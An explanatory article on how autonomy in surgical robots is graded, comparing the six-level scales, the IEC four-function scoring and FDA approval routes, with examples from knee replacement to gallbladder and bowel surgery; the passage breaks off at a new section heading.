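# Levels of autonomy in surgical robots and the regulation of systems that choose their own actions

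## What surgical robots do and how medical devices are approved

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds or moves instruments in a patient's body during an operation. Surgeons first used one in 1985, for brain biopsies (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*). In 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold in the United States, cleared its first surgical robot, AESOP, an arm that positions the surgeon's camera. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, counted 49 distinct surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures in 2025 with the best-known family, Intuitive's da Vinci, according to company figures cited by Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From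 Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*.

In nearly all of these operations, the surgeon decides what happens to the tissue, and the machine adds steadiness, reach or precision. Laboratories have also built robots that choose their own movements, and a few have operated on live animals. Device regulation has mostly dealt with tools, where the maker is responsible for how the tool performs and the surgeon for how it is used. The central question is what changes for a regulator when the device chooses the action instead of the surgeon.

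### Where the decision sits in three kinds of robot

Engineers describe a robot's work as a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The cycle is a convenient way to compare how machines that look alike perform the same movement, such as bringing a cutting tool to the right spot and cutting.

On a da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient, and moves a pair of hand controls. Three or four mechanical arms on a cart beside the patient hold the camera and instruments and reproduce the surgeon's movements, an arrangement called teleoperation. The computer can shrink a movement or filter out a tremor, but it never starts a movement itself. The surgeon decides whether and where to cut. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes such a device as "not actually a robot" because it cannot perform surgery without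 direct human control. Recent improvements have not changed this division of work. Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on the da Vinci 5 in September 2026, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. Force feedback improves sensing by letting the surgeon feel how hard an instrument is pressing.

A robot's appearance is a poor guide to who is making the decisions. In July 2026, engineers and surgeons announced that humanoid robots, five feet tall and holding ordinary keyhole instruments, had removed gallbladders from live pigs. The robots were teleoperated, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that a single senior surgeon performed both operations from a console.

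With a bone-milling robot, the surgeon decides what to cut before the operation. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps of a knee replacement. Before the operation, the surgeon selects an implant and fits it to a computer model of the patient's knee built from a CT scan, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. In the operating room, the team pins the leg rigidly to the machine. The surgeon then marks landmarks on the thigh bone and shin bone so that the software can align them with the model. The surgeon starts the cutter and keeps an override button within reach while the robot makes every cut in the plan.

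While it cuts, the machine monitors bone movement and works within a defined space, but it cannot distinguish between types of tissue. The surgeon therefore has to move soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the machine. If the knee lies outside the working space, the team may have to abandon the robot and finish by conventional means. Liow and colleagues did so in 10% of their robotic knee replacements at a Singapore hospital.

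Newer milling robots let the surgeon change the plan during the operation. With CUVIS-joint, made by the Korean company Curexo, the surgeon can do this after testing the tension of the soft tissues, and the arm then mills to the revised plan. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, followed one surgeon's first 60 patients with the system and found the leg within three degrees of straight in 57 of them. They had no comparison group, so the study shows that the arm carries out plans accurately, but not whether patients do better than with other methods.

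A learned policy is software, trained on examples or by trial and error, that turns what a robot senses into its next movement, so nobody draws the path beforehand. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental robot with a two-layer policy that performs part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the tubes that hold the organ in place. The upper layer takes in camera images and produces a short instruction in ordinary words, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper a little closer. The lower layer turns the instruction into arm movements. According to the project page, the team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 pig gallbladders. For some of these, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

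The robot completed the clipping and cutting on all eight new gallbladders without human intervention. At one point the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once, and the upper layer issued a correction that sent it to one. No surgeon had planned or approved that movement; people had chosen only which part of the operation the robot should do and which examples it should learn from. The organs were *ex vivo* (removed from the body), so the robot did not have to cope with breathing or real bleeding, although the team tried red dye as a stand-in for blood.

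Yee and colleagues tested a learned policy in live rabbits, with decisions divided between the software and the surgeon. Five times a second, the software read the camera image and the positions of two instruments, planned a short series of movements and carried out a few of them. It also decided when to apply the electric current that cut through the appendix. The surgeon pressed a key to set the phase of the operation (approach, lift, approach for the cut, or cut). The software was supposed to recognise the phase, but its estimates matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. The robot completed the appendix removal in three of four animals. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot at the hand-over to the policy, before the policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. An account of a robot's autonomy therefore needs to specify which decisions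 the robot makes.

### Automatic and autonomous

An automatic machine follows a fixed program, while an autonomous one chooses between options. The distinction is not sharp, because almost any program contains some branching. A workable test is whether the person who started the machine could have listed its movements in advance. The person who starts the bone mill could, because the plan contains the cuts. Neither the person who starts the gallbladder robot nor its builders could list its movements in advance.

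By that test TSolution One is automatic, although Liow and colleagues call it "active-autonomous". Lee and colleagues also say it has a good deal of autonomy, but for a different reason. They say the robot's software makes the patient-specific plan, whereas Liow and colleagues describe a surgeon choosing and fitting the implant. Much of the disagreement over how autonomous a robot is comes from details like this, and the same disagreement carries over into the scales that grade autonomy.

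Official usage does not separate the two words either. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by a deputy director of the FDA office that handles surgical devices, defines autonomous devices as those that perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. A bone mill performs a task with limited intervention, so it would seem to qualify even though it doesn't choose anything. Agler's examples include surgical robots with autonomous assistance features, although the FDA has also said that these devices are not really robots.

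Closed-loop control falls between the fixed program and the learned policy. The device measures a bodily signal and uses it to adjust treatment without waiting for a person. For example, nobody can list in advance the doses that a formula-based insulin pump will give tonight, but an engineer can write down the rule that will produce them. A learned policy has no such short rule to inspect, which affects the evidence a regulator can ask for.

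### Where the person stands

Whether a machine is automatic or autonomous depends on the machine itself, not on what a person is doing when it acts.

In a human-in-the-loop design, the device cannot act until a person chooses or approves the action. The semi-automatic defibrillators in railway stations and offices work this way. They analyse the heart rhythm and charge themselves, but deliver no shock until the rescuer presses the button.

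Under supervised autonomy, the device chooses and acts while a person watches and can stop it. A familiar example is a hospital ventilator with closed-loop control, which changes its own settings as the patient's breathing changes, provided a nurse or doctor is at the bedside. The rabbit experiment was also supervised autonomy, because the surgeon watched from a console and could take back control at any moment.

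Unsupervised autonomy means that a device chooses and carries out actions with no clinician watching at that moment. An example is an insulin pump that adjusts its delivery while the wearer sleeps.

Approving and supervising differ in practice when the person's attention slips. A defibrillator waiting for approval does nothing if the rescuer hesitates, but a supervised ventilator keeps running if the clinician looks away. Agler lists the possibility that a device may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it as one of the risks of autonomy. Staffing can also move a device from one category to another with no change to its software. Agler notes as a benefit of closed-loop ventilators that each caregiver could look after more patients in a pandemic, but a nurse with many ventilators does not watch each one as closely as a nurse with only one.

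A single operation can combine these arrangements, as when the surgeon approves the bone mill's plan and then supervises the cutting. Yang and colleagues propose something similar for robots that steer a catheter through blood vessels. The system would suggest a plan for one part of the procedure, a clinician would review and approve it, and the robot would carry it out under close supervision.

### What a device regulator decides

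A regulator assesses a medical device for the use its manufacturer specifies, called the intended use. It considers how much harm the device could do and whether the evidence is adequate for that use and that risk. The intended use can be narrow. For example, the FDA has cleared robotically assisted devices for removing the womb or the prostate, operations that many cancer patients undergo, based on 30 days of follow-up. It has not authorised any of them specifically for treating cancer, because nobody has established their effect on survival or recurrence.

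The statement of intended use can also specify who is in charge. In the copy of TSolution One's statement that Innolitics publishes, the robotic tool implements the plan "under the direction of the surgeon". *Tsolution One Surgical System*, an entry in the US device database AccessGUDID, places the machine in a category whose definition includes the words "a functional extension of the surgeon". Both descriptions treat the robot as the surgeon's instrument, even though it mills bone by itself.

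The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices are low-risk and must meet general rules that apply to all devices. Class II devices are moderate-risk and must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for that type of device. Class III devices are high-risk.

Three routes to market matter for surgical robots:

- **510(k) clearance** is for a device that the manufacturer shows to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, its predicate.
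- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. Once the FDA grants it, the device can serve as a predicate for others.
- **Premarket approval (PMA)** is the strictest route, for high-risk devices, which must show safety and effectiveness on their own evidence.

Nearly all surgical robots have reached the market through 510(k), including Intuitive's da Vinci systems. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues counted, 44 went through 510(k) and five through De Novo, and all were class II. The FDA (2026) cleared CUVIS-joint through 510(k) on 25 March 2026, also as a class II device. It did so under a regulation for "stereotaxic instruments", a category that began with rigid frames for guiding a probe to a point in the nervous system. Agler advises manufacturers to talk to the agency early, since adding an autonomous function to a class II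 device may mean that it needs a PMA.

In Europe, a manufacturer puts the CE mark on a device to declare that it meets European requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

US law also regulates devices separately from medical practice. The FDA reviews the robot but generally does not regulate how a doctor uses it on a particular patient, and the states license doctors. A surgeon may therefore use a cleared robot on a patient with cancer even though the FDA has not authorised the robot as a cancer treatment.

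That separation is easy to keep up while a licensed surgeon makes every decision about the patient. Lee and colleagues write that the more automated robots now on the market limit their risk by having the surgeon review the automated actions and decide which to carry out. They doubt that this will be enough for machines with more autonomy. They also report a concern that regulators may come to see such machines as practising medicine, which Lee and colleagues consider more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

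## The six-level scale and its variants

Most researchers grade a surgical robot's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Medical robotics*, a two-page editorial in *Science Robotics*, noting that cars had such a scale and medical robots did not. They offered it as one possible framework for discussion and meant it for all medical robots, including powered artificial legs. The 2026 review by a different Yang and colleagues uses the same six levels and notes that no robot has reached the highest.

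Yang and colleagues based their scale on the one for driving automation published by SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards. At SAE level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. At SAE level 4, the car can handle those conditions even if the driver does not respond. Yang and colleagues kept the numbers and most of the names but changed the meaning of level 3. Their level 3 robot proposes a way of doing a task and waits for the surgeon to approve it. Later authors have used both meanings, which probably explains much of the confusion about the middle of the scale.

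### Who does what at each level

At level 0 (no autonomy), the robot follows the user's commands. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots here, including those that scale down the surgeon's movements, because the instrument still makes the movement the surgeon wants.

At level 1 (robot assistance), the surgeon keeps continuous control and the robot adds mechanical guidance. One example is a virtual fixture, a boundary set in software that makes the robot resist the surgeon's hand when the instrument nears a forbidden area.

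At level 2 (task autonomy), the surgeon hands a specific task to the robot. In the editorial's example, the surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews them while the surgeon watches and steps in if necessary.

At level 3 (conditional autonomy), the robot works out strategies for a task. The surgeon picks one or approves the robot's choice, and the robot can then do the task without close oversight.

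At level 4 (high autonomy), the robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor. Yang and colleagues compare the robot to a resident, a surgeon in training who operates under a senior surgeon's supervision.

At level 5 (full autonomy), the robot needs no human. It could perform an entire operation or, on a broad reading, every operation a general surgeon performs. The editorial calls this science fiction.

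Yang and colleagues do not list the roles one by one, but most of them follow from the definitions.

| Level | Who starts the task | Who works out the strategy | Who selects it | Who carries it out | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon |
| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with guidance from the robot | Surgeon |
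| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon, ready to step in |
| 3 | Surgeon, by approving a strategy | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon, but not closely |
| 4 | Not stated | Robot | Robot | Robot | Qualified doctor |
| 5 | Not stated | Robot | Robot | Robot | Nobody needed |

From level 1 to level 2, the surgeon's control of the instrument changes from continuous to discrete. At level 1, the instrument stops when the surgeon's hands stop. At level 2, the surgeon starts the task and can interrupt it, but the instrument moves with nobody's hands on the controls. If the surgeon looks away for three seconds, the robot may put a needle through tissue in that time. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (2021), Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues depicted this change as a switch that passes control from the surgeon to the machine and back. They argued that manufacturers and regulators have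 to deal with the switch before autonomy can enter the operating room.

A level 3 robot has a human-in-the-loop design and waits for approval before it acts. A level 4 robot works under supervised autonomy, making the medical decision itself and acting on it unless the surgeon stops it in time.

The scale is less consistent about how closely the surgeon has to watch. The surgeon monitors the robot at level 2, need not watch closely at level 3, and supervises again at level 4. The editorial's other example of level 3 is an artificial leg that senses when the wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention. The leg fits the part of the definition about oversight but not the part about approval, because it doesn't offer the wearer a choice of strategies.

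### Joining two ends of bowel

Suturing is the standard example in this literature. After removing a diseased section of bowel, a surgeon has to sew the two open ends together in a ring that does not leak. This join is called an anastomosis.

**Level 0.** The surgeon drives the needle through every stitch by teleoperation.

**Level 1.** The surgeon still drives the needle, but the robot might keep it inside a set boundary, or move the instruments in time with the patient's breathing so that the bowel seems motionless. Attanasio and colleagues describe a suturing experiment in which this kind of motion compensation cut the rate of missed targets by a third.

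At **Level 2**, the surgeon outlines the join and the robot sews it. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an experimental machine with a purpose-built suturing tool, had an automatic mode, in which it calculated the position of each stitch from the surgeon's outline, and a manual mode, in which the surgeon set every position. On artificial tissue, STAR finished five times faster than a surgeon controlling a robot.

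**Level 3.** The robot finds the edges of the bowel in live three-dimensional images and plans the position and length of each stitch, so the surgeon no longer draws anything. Once the surgeon approves the plan, the robot sews and revises the plan as the tissue shifts. By 2021, laboratories had shown parts of this. One system chose its own stitch positions on *ex vivo* tissue and was faster and more accurate than a human operator. With another, the surgeon marked the region and the robot planned the rest. Attanasio and colleagues found no study of what such a robot should do after dropping the needle or tangling the thread.

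**Level 4.** The robot would also take over decisions that surgeons now make, such as whether the two ends are healthy enough to join or need to be cut back further. It would then carry out the whole sequence while a surgeon watched. Attanasio and colleagues knew of no concrete example.

**Level 5.** The robot would do the same with no surgeon, and would have to handle emergencies such as sudden bleeding.

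The example also shows how small the difference between levels 2 and 3 can be. Attanasio and colleagues define a level 2 robot as one that cannot set any of the parameters for planning its task. STAR's automatic mode set some of them, since it chose where each stitch went, but they keep it at level 2 because the surgeon drew the outline. Someone who thought the spacing of stitches was the important decision could reasonably put it at level 3.

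### How later authors changed the levels

Attanasio and colleagues kept Yang's level names and numbers but made planning the main test. On their scale, a level 2 robot performs a task to the surgeon's specification, a level 3 robot also plans the task, and a level 4 robot plans a sequence of tasks. The planning test is easier to apply than "medical decisions", which the 2017 editorial does not define. They left out level 5 because they had no examples to review.

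They also widened level 1. Yang's level 1 robot guides the surgeon's movements mechanically, whereas Attanasio and colleagues also count help that only provides information. A level 0 robot can reach level 1 on their scale if software suggests where to make the incisions or draws a hidden tumour on the camera image. One of their examples, a magnetic colonoscope, changes level during a procedure. The doctor steers it at level 1, but when the doctor wants to look backwards along the bowel, an algorithm takes over and bends the tip round, which is level 2.

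Haidegger (2019), in *Autonomy for Surgical Robots*, focused on human supervision instead. *Autonomous Surgical Robotics at Task and Subtask Levels* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2020) explains this choice by arguing that Yang's scale gives no way to determine how much human supervision a robot needs, which is a fundamental problem in the middle levels, where most current autonomous abilities fall.

Haidegger therefore renamed level 3 "supervised autonomy". The robot completes large sections of an operation and makes minor decisions, while a person supervises all of it. The supervisor must have situation awareness, which means perceiving what the robot is doing, understanding it and being able to predict what it will do next. At Haidegger's level 4, the robot carries out a complete procedure from a plan that a human has approved, and the person can intervene only by pressing an emergency stop. The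 robot must be able to finish even if nobody responds properly to its request for help, a condition taken from SAE level 4. At his level 5, the robot succeeds where even the best human operator would fail, which is a stricter requirement than operating without a human.

The name is easy to misread, because robots at several levels of Haidegger's scale could count as supervised autonomy in the general sense.

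*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) later added two scales, because a level of autonomy does not show how hard the job is. One grades the surroundings from 1, a training board, to 5, realistic tissue that changes shape and structure during the work. The other grades the task, also from 1 to 5. Moving pegs on a training board scores 1, suturing scores 4 and stopping acute bleeding scores 5.

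The fourth version is Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), which Lee and colleagues used for their review of FDA-cleared robots. They combined the earlier scales, took advice from surgeons, and specified who generates, selects, executes and monitors each action. They grade a robot by the most autonomous thing it can do. Level 0 means that the surgeon is using no robotic equipment, so the grades for robots start at 1.

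| | Yang and colleagues | Attanasio and colleagues | Haidegger | Lee and colleagues (LASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | Robot follows the user's commands | Surgeon alone controls the robot's motion | No active robot in use | No robotic equipment |
| **Level 1** | Robot guides, surgeon has continuous control | Robot guides movement or adds information | Teleoperation, tremor filtering, minor safety features | Teleoperation and other help under continuous control |
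| **Level 2** | Robot does a task that a human starts | Robot does a task to the surgeon's specification | Robot does certain tasks, perhaps only briefly | Robot runs preprogrammed actions for a task the surgeon selects |
| **Level 3** | Robot proposes, surgeon chooses or approves | Robot plans a task and updates the plan, surgeon approves | Robot does large sections under supervision | Robot proposes several plans, surgeon chooses or revises |
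| **Level 4** | Robot makes medical decisions under supervision | Robot plans and performs a sequence of tasks under supervision | Robot does a whole procedure to an approved plan, human can only stop it | Robot selects one plan, surgeon approves it, robot can finish alone |
| **Level 5** | No human needed | Not covered | Robot succeeds where the best human would fail | Robot needs no approval |
| **Teleoperated da Vinci** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
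| **Highest level at which a human approves the plan** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The da Vinci is at level 0 or level 1 depending on how the scale defines level 0. Yang and Attanasio define it as a robot that makes no decisions, which includes the da Vinci. Haidegger and Lee define it as surgery without a robot, so they put the da Vinci at level 1. LASR level 1 therefore covers everything at Yang's levels 0 and 1. Attanasio and colleagues place most commercial robots at level 0, and Lee and colleagues place most of them at level 1, but they are describing much the same machines.

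Some authors use the numbers more loosely still. A list of milestones in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2024) puts the da Vinci at level 0 for its FDA authorisation in 2000 and at level 2 for the first operations on tumours at the base of the tongue in 2005, although the surgeon controlled the instruments in those operations too.

The disagreement about approval has larger consequences. A robot that analyzes a patient's scans, selects one plan and waits for the surgeon's approval is at level 3 on Yang's scale, because the definition of that level explicitly includes approving a strategy the robot has selected. LASR puts the same robot at level 4, provided that it can also finish the procedure unaided. LASR level 3 is for robots that offer the surgeon several plans. The surgeon gives up approval at level 4 on Yang's scale, but only at level 5 in LASR. A regulator who wrote a rule for "level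 4 robots" without naming the scale would leave manufacturers unsure whether it covered machines that wait for approval.

### Catheters, endoscopes, ultrasound probes and dental drills

All four scales describe surgery in general. Pore, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures*, found the three that predate LASR hard to apply to catheters and flexible endoscopes, which a doctor threads through blood vessels, airways or the bowel. Much of the work in these procedures is getting the instrument to the target, a phase that the surgical scales do not consider. This is difficult because the instrument bends and rubs against the walls, so a push at the doctor's end may move the tip a little, a lot or not at all.

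Pore and colleagues therefore graded only the navigation, which they divided into finding the target, planning the path, and moving along it while replanning. Their levels run from 0 to 4. Consider a doctor who wants to reach a polyp, a growth on the wall of the bowel:

- At level 0, the doctor does everything.
- At level 1, the doctor steers continuously and the robot helps with the movement.
- At level 2, the doctor marks points along the way or demonstrates a path, and the robot drives between the points.
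- At level 3, the doctor gives only the destination, and the software plans the route and changes it as the bowel moves.
- At level 4, the software also finds the polyp in the scans.

This replaces Yang's "medical decisions" with something an engineer can check, namely whether the software or the doctor identified the target. The doctor still supervises at level 4. A robot could also have one level for navigation and another for what it does on arrival, such as removing a polyp. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (2026) describes the same trend in surgical robotics more widely, where researchers increasingly grade autonomy by task or subtask rather than by operation.

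Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements and challenges in autonomous endovascular interventional robotics*, keep six levels for robots that work in blood vessels, but they record separately how much the human and the robot contribute to sensing, decision-making, low-level control and physical movement. They record sensing separately because these robots depend on flat X-ray images that show the vessels clearly only with injected dye, which can cause serious harm in high doses. The robots also lack the sense of touch that doctors use to make up for the missing depth. A robot may therefore move a wire very well and still need a doctor to interpret the images.

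At level 2 on this scale, the surgeon authorises each subtask, such as a short stretch of navigation. At level 3, the robot proposes and carries out a plan with several steps, and the human mainly oversees it and intervenes only when necessary. The requirement for approval thus seems to end after level 2, earlier than on any of the general scales.

Flexible needles that a robot steers through tissue raise a similar navigation problem, but Attanasio and colleagues discuss them under level 3 of the general scale, because the tissue deforms as the needle advances and the robot has to keep updating its plan.

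Robotic ultrasound is further from surgery, since the robot presses a probe against the skin and does not cut. *Medical Robotics for Ultrasound Imaging* (von Haxthausen, Böttger and colleagues, 2021) grades it on a nine-level scale called level of robot autonomy (LORA), which runs from teleoperation at 1 to full autonomy at 9. Using the scale requires defining the task first, and the paper defines it as acquiring an image of a particular part of the body, including the first placement of the probe.

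The grades depend on where the task is defined to start. One robot could follow an artery down the leg by itself once a physician had put the probe in the right place, and it scored 6. Another used a depth camera to find the patient and plan its own scan, and it scored 7, the highest grade in the review. If von Haxthausen and colleagues had defined the task as starting when the probe touches the skin, the first robot might have scored as high as the second. A LORA 7 is two levels short of full autonomy, so it does not rank above the top of Yang's scale.

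*A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions* (2026) sorts systems into only three classes: remote-controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous. A system's class depends on whether the physician or the machine handles each part of the scan, including keeping the right pressure on the skin, judging whether the image is good enough, and recovering when the scan fails. A general surgical scale does not cover judging an image, which is much of a sonographer's skill.

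Yang's scale needed less adaptation for dental implant robots. A dentist plans the position of the implant on a scan, and the robot helps to drill the hole and insert the implant. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba-Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses Yang's levels and places current systems at levels 1 and 2. With a level 1 system such as Yomi, made by the US company Neocis, the dentist holds the drill and the robot's arm restricts the drill's movement.

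Level 2 covered robots that behave quite differently, so Jorba-Garcia and colleagues divided it. With a semi-active robot, the dentist moves the arm into the patient's mouth before the automated drilling begins. An active robot moves to the site by itself once the dentist has defined the path in and out. Both drill the implant site according to the dentist's plan, but they differ in who controls the drill as it enters the mouth. This difference matters for safety even though it involves no medical decision.

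Kume, Taira and colleagues (2026), in *In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)*, assigned levels to individual runs rather than to the robot. Their robot pushes a colonoscope through a plastic model of the bowel, using software trained on an expert's insertions. They called a run level 4 if the robot finished without help, and level 3 if a person had to take over when the software could not decide what to do. They acknowledge that their level 3 departs from the original definition. It is closer to the SAE meaning, in which the driver takes over when the car cannot continue.

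Of the 72 runs analysed, 62 counted as level 4 and 10 as level 3. Another 15 were excluded because lubricant on the lens made the images unreadable. The robot and its software were the same throughout, so the level here measures how well a run went. On Yang's scale, the system would arguably be at level 2 on every run, since a person gave it one specific task and it made no medical decision.

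## Scoring autonomy function by function, and why scales disagree

A level from 0 to 5 reduces several facts about a robot to one number. Two people who agree on every fact may still choose different numbers because they disagree about which fact matters most. The alternative is to keep the facts separate, as *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) does. This technical report is from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, and engineers usually call it IEC TR 60601-4-1.

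The technical report describes a device by its degree of autonomy, which depends on who performs four functions: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring what is happening. Each function may be performed by a person, the device or both. For a row of stitches, generating means working out where the stitches could go, and selecting means choosing one arrangement. Executing means passing the needle through the tissue, and monitoring means following the state of the tissue and noticing when a stitch goes wrong.

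In March 2017, just after Yang and colleagues published their six levels, Haidegger wrote that the levels were very much in line with the IEC's work. He and Nagy later described their own 0-to-5 levels as a simplification of the degree of autonomy, meant for judging in general terms how far surgical robots have developed. Most of the disagreements about particular robots come from the information lost in this simplification.

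### From defining a robot to scoring any device

IEC's guidance grew out of an attempt to define a medical robot. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added the phrase "degree of autonomy" to its robot vocabulary in 1994, but according to Nagy and Haidegger nobody defined it properly until the 2017 technical report. A joint IEC and ISO working group, which first met in June 2011, thought the phrase would help to separate medical robots from other equipment. The group later concluded that every medical robot has a degree of autonomy but some ordinary medical equipment does too, so it wrote the guidance for electrical medical equipment in general.

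The group also listed inconsistencies in the vocabulary of existing equipment standards. It recommends that manufacturers avoid the word "automatic" when describing a degree of autonomy, because standards already use it for some devices of this kind but not others. It defines "autonomous" as having full autonomy, which no surgical robot now in use has. It advises care with this word too, because people often use it for any high degree of autonomy without saying how high.

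IEC gives three example methods for turning the four functions into a classification. The descriptive method matches the device to one of several verbal descriptions of how person and machine divide the work. The binary method allows each function only two values. The weighted method grades each function separately, so a function that person and device share can count in part. IEC does not require any one method. Its worked example on image-guided radiotherapy uses both the descriptive and binary methods, and its example on defibrillators uses the descriptive method.

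IEC also does not require manufacturers to score their devices. The document is guidance, and IEC states that it is unsuitable as a basis for a test procedure. The working group considered higher levels of autonomy too new and too quick to change for a general standard.

The 2017 edition is still current, but IEC is preparing to replace it. In August 2024 IEC approved a working draft of a second edition for the next stage of drafting. The work now continues under a new number as a technical specification, a different type of document, which IEC registered on 1 April 2026. The proposal, *PNW TS 62A-1712 ED1*, gives an administrative reason for the change of type. The change of scope matters more, because the new document, *Medical electrical equipment*, will also cover medical software, including software outside the family of standards to which the 2017 report belongs. Its title refers to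 a "level" of autonomy instead of a "degree". The published scope does not define these levels, so they may not match any of the 0-to-5 scales.

### Three devices scored

IEC works through six examples in an annex: a powered exoskeleton for the legs, a robot that reshapes bone, instrument exchange on a surgical robot, a teleoperated surgical robot, image-guided radiotherapy and an automated external defibrillator (AED). The table below covers three of these device types. **Its scores are illustrative and do not come from IEC.** They are based on the earlier accounts of bone milling and public defibrillators, and on *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* by Chinzei (2019), who led the project to write the first international safety standard for surgical robots. A function scores 0 if a person performs it, 1 if the device does, and ½ if they share it.

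| Function | Teleoperated robot making a cut | Bone-shaping robot milling to a plan | Semi-automatic defibrillator giving a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generate** | 0: surgeon decides where the cut could go | ½: surgeon chooses and positions the implant, software works out the cutter's path | 1: device analyses the rhythm and works out whether a shock would help |
| **Select** | 0: surgeon | 0: surgeon approves the plan | ½: device allows a shock only for certain rhythms, rescuer can decline to give it |
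| **Execute** | 0: robot copies the surgeon's hand | 1: robot | ½: rescuer presses the button, device delivers the shock |
| **Monitor** | 0: surgeon watches the camera image | ½: robot tracks the bone, surgeon watches the soft tissue | ½: device reads the heart rhythm, rescuer keeps people clear |
| **Total** | 0 | 2 | 2½ |

The teleoperated robot's score of zero is debatable. Chinzei describes the da Vinci as totally controlled by the surgeon, but adds that it can improve movements to a limited extent, for example by cancelling tremor. Under a weighted method, it could get a fraction of a point for execution, but a binary method allows only a full point or none.

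ISO defines a robot as a mechanism with a degree of autonomy, so on a strict reading, a machine that scores zero because it only copies the surgeon's hand is not a robot. Chinzei's group avoided this problem by writing its standard for "robotically assisted surgical equipment". The group chose the term partly to emphasise that these machines assist surgeons rather than replace them. Its definition does not mention how the software controls the machine, so the standard covers both the da Vinci and the bone mill.

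The bone-shaping robot's score for generating options is uncertain because "option" could mean either the size and position of the implant, which the surgeon generated, or the path of the cutter, which the software generated. Chinzei uses the second meaning, describing a system that generates the path from three-dimensional images and an operator who approves it and then monitors the machine. A binary score would be 0 or 1 depending on which meaning the scorer used.

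The defibrillator has the highest total, although it has no moving arm and is not usually called a robot. The device, rather than the rescuer, judges whether the patient needs a shock. A fully automatic model, which gives the shock without waiting for a button press, would score 3½.

These totals give the four functions equal weight, which is a choice. Suppose instead that execution counts *w* times as much as each of the other functions. The bone-shaping robot then scores 1 + *w*, and the semi-automatic defibrillator scores 2 + *w*/2. The defibrillator ranks higher when *w* is below 2, the two tie at 2, and the robot ranks higher when *w* is above 2. Someone who cares most about what moves the blade will therefore call the robot more autonomous than the defibrillator, while someone who cares most about who decides on treatment will rank them the other way. The four separate scores are more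 useful than the total because they don't depend on this preference.

### An older division of the same work

In 2000, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation differently from the IEC's four functions. Their stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each can have its own level of automation. Marano, Barone and colleagues use this division in *The robotic PIANO* (2026), a review of how surgeons control robots, and point out that automation redistributes work across the stages rather than simply taking a task away from a person.

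In the older division, carrying out the action corresponds to the IEC's "execute", while selecting a decision covers both "generate" and "select". Separating these two is more useful for surgical robots because it distinguishes a surgeon who draws up a plan from one who approves the robot's plan. Both make the final selection, but only the first generates the options. Under the older division, this is a difference of degree within one stage.

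The older division is better at describing machines that interpret images. Software that outlines a hidden tumour on the camera image does much of the analysis, but the surgeon decides where to cut and makes the cut. IEC's functions have no obvious place for this help except as part of monitoring. The help can matter a great deal, because a wrong outline may mislead the surgeon even though the surgeon makes every decision.

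Monitoring can also mean two things that are easy to confuse, either following the patient's condition to decide what to do or watching an action to catch mistakes. The defibrillator does the first when it reads the heart rhythm, and the rescuer does the second when checking that nobody is touching the patient. Supervised autonomy depends on the second kind, which the older division doesn't treat as a separate stage.

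Neither division records who has the right to start an action, veto it or take over. Marano and colleagues list these rights separately, together with responsibility for rescuing the patient when something fails. The rights can differ between devices with similar scores. A rescuer can refuse to give a shock that the defibrillator advises, but cannot order one it does not advise. The surgeon at the bone mill can both change the plan beforehand and stop the cutter.

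Marano and colleagues also propose recording control separately for each phase of an operation, because an arrangement that works during a planned dissection may fail during stapling or sudden bleeding. Their proposal is untested, and they have not yet checked whether two observers would classify the same operation the same way. Observers already disagree when they use the simpler scales.

### The same kind of robot at levels 2, 3 and 4

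Robots that cut or drill bone to an approved plan now appear in the literature at three different levels.

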